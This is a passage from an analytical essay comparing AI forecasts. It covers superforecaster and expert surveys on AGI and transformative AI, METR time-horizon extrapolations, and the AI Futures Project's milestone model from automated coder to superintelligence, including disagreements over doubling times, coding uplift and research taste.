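In the tournament, "advanced AI" meant a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. A follow-up survey asked about AGI and transformative AI, defined by their economic effects.

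| Milestone | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, by the four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050; 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050; 85% by 2100 |
| AGI: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or AI has a comparably profound effect | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI: world output in one year exceeds the previous record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

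Superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. They also forecast whether Bostrom would say that AGI exists, and interpolating linearly between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% by 2070. Their estimate for AGI therefore depended on how its existence would be decided.

The definitions may not account for the whole difference. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and had people work in teams, while the follow-up did neither. The number of respondents also differed, although Hadshar found the same 2060 median for advanced AI among the superforecasters who completed both. ChatGPT came out during the follow-up, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and its release would presumably have made people expect AI sooner, not later.

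Some answers were inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts the figures were 36% and 61%. The group also gave transformative AI a 3.8% median chance by 2070, but only 3% when asked about the same rate of growth by 2100. Small differences between these forecasts therefore mean little, but a fall from 50% to 13% is too large to attribute to careless answers.

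The tournament also helps to separate the effect of who is forecasting from the effect of the definition. Hadshar judges the tournament's advanced-AI milestone to be harder than Metaculus' weaker question and easier than its stronger one. In October 2022 Metaculus forecasters gave 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stronger one, so they would presumably have put the tournament's milestone somewhere in between. The superforecasters put it at 2060, at least 20 years later. That gap is larger than the roughly 12 years between Metaculus' two dates, so the difference between the groups of forecasters mattered more than the difference between Metaculus' definitions.

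The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also forecast a large gap between milestones. Participants forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Their conditional dates for AGI were 20 years later for experts and 19 for superforecasters. A long gap is reasonable, because completing a day's programming is a much narrower achievement than beating strong professionals in every office occupation, but the survey doesn't show that the gap should be two decades.

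The panel seems to underestimate near-term progress. When the survey began, the record for an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that benchmark results had outpaced most participants' expectations. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but the panel could underestimate progress in programming and still be right that the hardest occupations will take decades.

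### The AI Futures sequence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts much shorter gaps between its milestones. It starts with an automated coder, followed by a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all the human researchers at an AI company. The later milestones are TED-AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

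With Kokotajlo's settings from April 2026, the model forecasts about a year between an automated coder and ASI. Lifland was less certain in December 2025, giving that step a 30% chance of taking under a year and a 60% chance of taking under three. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update had dates close to Lifland's overall, but expected a longer gap between the automated coder and TED-AI, with the first arriving sooner and the second later.

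The milestones are also hard to judge. In a discussion of the April update, one reader objected that the definition of an automated coder relies on a choice between engineers and AI systems that no company actually has to make. Losing every engineer might be a catastrophe, a manageable setback or no loss at all, and the definition doesn't specify how much harm the company would accept. Another reader objected to the word "virtually" in the definition of TED-AI, since the last 1% of tasks may be much harder than the 1% before it. The forecasters acknowledged the weaknesses of the automated coder definition but had not found a better one.

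In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028 for TED-AI but December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. A reader asked how the second could come later, since a machine that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should be able to do AI research. The one-month gap is well within the uncertainty, but the order has the same problem as the survey dates for HLMI and full automation of labour.

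### Dates for an automated coder

The April forecasts extrapolated METR's time horizon. Lifland explained in the comments why his model gave a later date than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. Switching to Lifland's doubling time alone moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo also required the coder to complete tasks that would take a person about a year, with an 80% success rate, while Lifland set the requirement at 125 years. Switching to Lifland's requirement as well moved the date another 14 months, to December 2029.

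Increasing the horizon from 1 year to 125 years takes about seven doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take 31 months, but in the model they take only 14. The model assumes that AI speeds up its own development and that long horizons become easier to double, so even the date for the first milestone depends partly on software progress accelerating.

In August the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Readers criticised this method because sales can grow without much improvement in the product. The project prefers the other method, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast.

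In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The table repeats this calculation from August 2026 with other estimates of the current uplift.

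| Estimate of current uplift | Growth needed in uplift minus 1 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 475-fold | Spring 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 19-fold | Spring 2028 |
| 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | About 6-fold | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its study understated how much AI helps developers, because those who found it useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may have overstated it. Uncertainty about how much AI helps today is enough to move the forecast date by two and a half years.

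Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the authors chose the inputs for each method and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not allow for regulation or a deliberate slowdown.

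### When AI does the research

After the automated coder milestone, the forecast depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, design useful experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding alone soon stops helping because a company has a limited number of chips for running experiments. With better research taste, it can make more progress from each one.

AI researchers with better taste find the next improvement more easily, but the easiest ideas run out. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years if each takes 20% less time than the one before, but 26 years if each takes 20% more. A modest change in the balance between these two effects therefore determines whether AI ability explodes or progress stays ordinary for a long time.

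Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how quickly taste improves. In April, Kokotajlo's setting was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Changing only that setting to Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthened the step from automated coder to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. According to AI Futures Project analysis, it is by far the most important setting for the speed of this stage. Other settings can make the acceleration fade until the company gets more computing power.

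Some forecasters doubt that automated research would have such dramatic effects. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, aimed to find where the two sides disagree. The best argument for doubt is that experiments could limit the pace of research. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past efficiency gain in language models to changes whose benefits grow with scale. If researchers can discover such changes only by training large models, a company with thousands of automated researchers but no additional chips would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

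Kokotajlo and Lifland include a shortage of computing power in their model. They disagree with the sceptics about how far good judgement can replace experiments, which nobody has measured at the scale of a leading laboratory. Their August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, so they left out the hardest part of the job, which is deciding what to work on when nobody will know for months whether the choice was right.

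Sceptics also question whether coding uplift measures progress towards replacing programmers. One reader of the August update argued that a tool that makes an engineer 30 times faster may still be useless without the engineer. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so rising uplift shows how close it is to doing all of it. That is plausible if the remaining work resembles what AI has already taken over. But if the remaining work is mainly deciding what to build and noticing when a plan has gone wrong, uplift could keep rising for years while companies still need people to do it.
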